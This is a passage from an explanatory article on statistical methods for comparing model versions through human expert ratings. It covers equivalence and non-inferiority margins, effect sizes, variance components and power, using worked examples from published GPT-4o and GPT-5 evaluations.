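| The new version is no worse (*non-inferior*) | The lower end of the 90% interval is above minus the margin |

A non-inferior version may still be worse by any amount smaller than the margin, so "no worse" is slightly misleading. Showing non-inferiority is still useful when the new version is cheaper or faster. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, credits a method with an "efficiency gain" if it is non-inferior and uses less of at least one resource, such as human review.

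But small losses can add up over several releases. If, for example, the margin is 0.3 points and each of five new versions is 0.25 points worse than the one before, all five could pass, and the last would be 1.25 points worse than the original. Comparing every release with the same old version prevents this, as long as the company keeps that version available.

### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test assumes that there is a difference big enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual method, *two one-sided tests*, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, had earlier explained to psychologists. With a margin of 0.5 points, it works like this:

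1. Fix the margin before collecting any ratings.
2. Test the assumption that the new version is worse by 0.5 points or more.
3. Test the assumption that it is better by 0.5 points or more.
4. If both tests reject their assumption at the 0.05 level, conclude that the difference is smaller than 0.5 points.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin gives the same answer as the two tests. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the 95% interval, which is stricter.

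For validity, the first assessment criterion, GPT-5's score minus GPT-4's was −0.21, with a standard error of 0.19. The 90% interval is

−0.21 ± 1.66 × 0.19, or about −0.53 to 0.10

This narrowly fails a margin of 0.5. The ratings rule out a GPT-5 lead of half a point but not a deficit of half a point, so they don't support "performed equally well". Three more linguists with similar scores would have been enough to pass. The same calculation for all five assessment criteria gives mixed results (own calculations):

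| Criterion | GPT-5's lead | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.5? | GPT-5 non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | −0.21 | −0.53 to 0.10 | No | No |
| Clarity of scoring rationale | 0.07 | −0.24 to 0.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Level appropriateness | 0.14 | −0.17 to 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| Depth and breadth of evaluation | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.95 | No | Yes |
| Feedback potential | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.53 | No | Yes |

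Level appropriateness would also fail with the stricter 95% interval, whose upper end would be 0.52. All these intervals cover only the uncertainty from raters, not from tasks or outputs.

Georgiou also set no margin in advance, so the 0.5 used here was chosen after the results were known. Someone who wanted the versions to be equivalent could look at the interval for validity and pick 0.55. *PRISM* (2026), a study of methods for steering language models, used a margin of 7 percentage points that a reviewer suggested after the researchers had seen their main results. All five comparisons fell within it, but the paper calls the test exploratory and says that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible.

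Another solution is to report the smallest margin that the data support, which is 0.53 for validity, and let readers decide whether a difference of that size matters. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops the theory behind such margins.

### A null result about raters

The same mistake is harder to spot when the null result is an interaction. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, a University of Minnesota team gave four medical experts explanations by GPT-4o and GPT-5 for 99 questions that models had got wrong. Two experts scored each explanation for logical coherence. GPT-5 scored 0.45 points higher on average, and the interaction between model and rater had a p-value of 0.978. The team took this as a sign that "all evaluators independently preferred GPT-5 outputs".

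But the interaction test asks whether the gap between the models differs from one expert to another. It doesn't ask whether each expert preferred GPT-5. Suppose four experts each score nine answers per version, and GPT-5's average leads are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.2 points. With the spread of scores in the Minnesota study, the interaction would have a p-value of about 0.24, although the fourth expert scored GPT-4o higher. (The leads are invented and the p-value is an own calculation.)

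The paper's conclusion may well be true. A p-value as high as 0.978 means that the gaps were more alike than chance would usually make them, so if the analysis treated the four experts separately, all four probably gave GPT-5 the higher average. The evidence for this is the similarity of the gaps rather than the lack of significance, since a p-value of 0.24 would also have been non-significant.

The test also cannot show that the experts' preferences were equally strong. If each expert scored about 50 answers per version and the scores were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two experts' gaps would be almost ±0.5 points (own calculation). One expert's preference for GPT-5 could therefore be stronger than another's by as much as the average gap. A confidence interval for each expert's gap would have answered both questions.

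### A "large" effect that is a small change

Readers can also misinterpret a significant result by mistaking a consistent difference for a large one. Kaya, Huri and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in sports injury care*, gave 15 invented cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5, each with a history, examination findings and scan results. The models had to give a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a time for returning to sport. Five orthopaedic specialists scored each answer from 0 to 5 without seeing the other version's answer to the same case.

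When Kaya and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to each case, GPT-5 typically scored only 0.20 points higher than GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30). If the five specialists gave whole-number scores, that difference amounts to one extra point from one specialist. A reader would probably conclude from the medians in the abstract, 4.00 for GPT-4o and 4.60 for GPT-5 (p = 0.007), that GPT-5's answers were about 0.6 points better, but the middle half of the scores ran from 3.80 to 4.80 for both versions.

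The paper also reports a *rank-biserial correlation* of 0.89 and calls it a large effect. This invented set of differences produces the same correlation, p-value, typical difference and confidence interval:

| GPT-5 minus GPT-4o | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

One can also choose scores with these differences that match both medians and all the quartiles. The set gives three kinds of effect size (own calculations).

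The *raw* effect is the difference in points, 0.20. It is the easiest to interpret for anyone who knows the scale.

A *standardized* effect is the raw effect divided by a standard deviation, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. By common benchmarks, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the result depends on which standard deviation is used. In this set, dividing by the standard deviation of scores between cases (about 0.53) gives 0.38, while dividing by the standard deviation of the differences (0.21) gives 0.94. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, similarly distinguish a general effect size, which divides by all the variation in scores, from an "operative" one, which leaves out variation that cancels in the comparison. Researchers who report a standardized effect should therefore state which standard deviation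 they used.

The *rank-biserial correlation* uses only the order of the differences. Leave out the four ties and rank the other 11 differences by size, ignoring their signs. The six differences of 0.2 share the average rank of 3.5, and one of them is negative. The positive ranks add up to 62.5 and the negative ones to 3.5, so the correlation is

(62.5 − 3.5) / 66 = 0.89

The correlation of 0.89 is close to 1 because GPT-5 almost never lost. If every difference were a tenth as large, the typical difference would be 0.02 points, but the correlation and the p-value would stay the same. The correlation therefore indicates that GPT-5 was consistently better, but doesn't measure how much better.

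The gap of 0.6 between the medians is a poor guide too, because each median depends only on the middle case in that version's ranking. Kaya and colleagues sensibly warn against treating this gap as evidence of a clinically meaningful benefit. They did no power analysis beforehand because they wanted to detect clinically meaningful differences rather than small ones, but the difference they detected was small.

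### Choosing a difference that matters

One way to choose a margin is to tie the scale to a judgement that people can make directly. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100 mm line. Doctors treat 9 mm as the smallest important difference because that is when patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal".

Version comparisons could borrow this method. In a pilot study, experts would score pairs of answers and say whether one was slightly better or both were about the same. The average score difference among the "slightly better" pairs would be a reasonable margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what result would change clinical practice. For a model, that might be the improvement needed before a surgeon could send an answer without editing it.

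If a difference had to reach half a point to matter, GPT-5 would be both significantly better than GPT-4o and practically equivalent to it in the sports injury study, because the interval from 0.10 to 0.30 excludes zero and lies within the half-point margin. If a quarter of a point were enough, we could not tell from this study whether the improvement matters, because the interval includes values above and below 0.25.

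*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used a margin of 0.25 points on a five-point scale to compare a small model with GPT-4o mini. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the paper concluded that the models were equivalent. It notes that a common rule, half the standard deviation of the ratings, would have allowed a margin of 0.44. Oddly, that rule treats larger differences as negligible when the ratings are noisier.

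The margin should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 percentage points for accuracy, but advises a smaller margin when a wrong action costs much more than a human review. A new version can stay within even a small margin despite a rare, serious failure. If it matches the old version on 49 answers out of 50 and scores 4 points lower on the other, its average falls by only 0.08 points. A hospital would therefore need a separate margin for how often the model gives dangerous answers.

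### What makes an estimate precise

Once researchers know which difference matters, they can work out how precise the study has to be. Suppose R raters all score K outputs per version on each of T tasks, using one criterion. The variance of the estimated version effect, which is the square of its standard error, is

a²/R + b²/T + 2c²/(TK) + 2e²/(RTK)

- *a* is how much the version effect varies between raters.
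- *b* is how much it varies between tasks.
- *c* is how much the quality of one version's outputs varies when it repeats a task.
- *e* is the error left over in a single rating.

All four are standard deviations in points. The last two terms contain a 2 because each version has its own outputs and its own ratings. Without the output term, this is the formula given earlier for random slopes, and Judd and colleagues give an equivalent one.

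Take a = 0.3, b = 0.5, c = 0.4 and e = 0.6, with one output per version. (These values are invented.) With 20 raters and one task, the variance is

0.0045 + 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.036 = 0.61

and the standard error is 0.78. With two raters and ten tasks, it is

0.045 + 0.025 + 0.032 + 0.036 = 0.138

and the standard error is 0.37. Both designs need 40 ratings. In the first, 93% of the variance comes from having a single task with one output per version, so even an unlimited number of raters would only reduce the standard error to 0.75.

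Researchers can do better still with 40 ratings if the experts don't all score the same texts. The last column shows how large the true difference must be for an 80% chance of a significant result, which is about 2.8 standard errors (own calculations):

| Design | Standard error | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 raters, all on the same task | 0.78 | 2.2 points |
| 4 raters, all on the same 5 tasks | 0.42 | 1.2 points |
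| 2 raters, both on the same 10 tasks | 0.37 | 1.0 points |
| 20 raters in pairs, a different task for each pair | 0.31 | 0.9 points |
| 20 raters, a different task for each | 0.26 | 0.7 points |

The last design is the most precise but leaves no way to check whether raters agree, so using pairs may be the better compromise. The design with two raters is also weaker than it looks. Two people give almost no information about how much raters in general differ, so the analysis could easily produce a standard error that is far too small.

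The invented value for variation between tasks may be too high. In Georgiou's study, GPT-5's average lead varied across the five domains with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which includes chance differences between single outputs, while b and c together imply about 0.75. Using 0.4 instead, the standard errors for the first and third designs would be 0.45 and 0.31 (own calculations). A design with more tasks would still be better, but by a smaller margin.

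The order reverses if raters disagree strongly about what a criterion means, as the psychiatrists did over whether answers stated the AI's limits. With a = 1, b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and the same e, the standard error is 0.38 for 20 raters on one task and 0.74 for two raters on ten tasks (own calculations).

### How many ratings are enough

*Power* is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues showed that language technology researchers had mostly neglected it. They collected 117 comparisons based on human ratings from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Most had three ratings per item, and 69% had 100 items or fewer.

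Card and colleagues then simulated studies, using the variation between raters and between items in several large datasets. Studies with three raters and 100 items usually lacked the power to detect a difference smaller than a fifth of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with less noisy ratings, detecting a difference of 0.2 points required at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

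Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. If a new version is truly better by 0.4 points and the standard error is 0.37, only about 19% of studies will find a significant difference. Those that do will estimate it at 0.73 points or more, nearly twice the true difference, because a smaller estimate wouldn't be significant. With a standard error of 0.78, the power falls to 8%, a significant estimate is at least 1.5 points, and about one in 12 significant results favours the wrong version (own calculations). If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will mainly see exaggerated estimates.

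Card and colleagues recommend planning a study by simulation:

1. Choose the smallest difference that matters.
2. Estimate how much raters, tasks and outputs vary, from a pilot study or earlier data.
3. Generate artificial ratings with these properties and run the planned analysis on them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the result is significant and in the right direction.

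They suggest trying a range of plausible values because the estimates in the second step are usually rough. A pilot also needs at least two outputs per version on each task, to separate random variation between runs from real differences between tasks.

Calculating power from the observed difference after a study is finished adds no information, and Card and colleagues advise against it. A result with p = 0.05 always gives a calculated power of about 50%, however many raters took part. The confidence interval already shows which differences the study could not rule out.

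To detect a difference of half a point under the first set of invented values, a study in which all ten experts score every task needs 28 tasks and 560 ratings. If only two of the ten score each task, it needs 40 tasks but just 160 ratings (own calculations from the formula). The second design takes much less work unless the tasks are a lot of work to write.

If two versions are truly equal, showing that they are equivalent within half a point takes about as much precision as detecting a half-point difference. If the newer one is truly 0.2 points better, the variance of the estimated difference has to be about half as large, because the confidence interval tends to lie closer to the margin (own calculations).

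Some studies with physicians calculate their sample size in advance. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which tests a rubric for model-written summaries of medical records, calculated that at least five raters should each complete 84 evaluations. That calculation was for validating the rubric, not for comparing versions of a model.

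Newer studies disagree about how to divide a fixed number of ratings. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, resampled nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to see which designs ranked translation systems most consistently. They recommend collecting one rating per item to cover as many items as possible, and strongly recommend having the same rater score every system's output for a given text. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, find that even five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that up to 100 can be worthwhile.

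Riley and colleagues wanted to estimate each system's average quality, whereas Homan and colleagues tested how well a model's responses match the spread of human opinion about an item, such as how toxic a comment is. Three people are too few to show that spread. A version comparison usually needs the average, so the advice from the translation study fits it better. The formula supports this, because with a fixed panel and a fixed number of ratings, spreading the ratings over more tasks shrinks the task and output terms and leaves the others unchanged.

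More tasks can't make up for having very few raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that earlier work, including Homan and colleagues', treated ratings of different items as unrelated even when they came from the same person. In one of their simulations, with 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations, accounting for who gave each rating raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. In another, based on comments that the same raters had scored in batches of 20, doing so raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500.

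Pandita and colleagues therefore recommend more raters, as Card and colleagues did. With the first set of invented values, differences between raters account for 79% of the variance in a study with three raters and 100 tasks (own calculation), so hiring more raters would help most.
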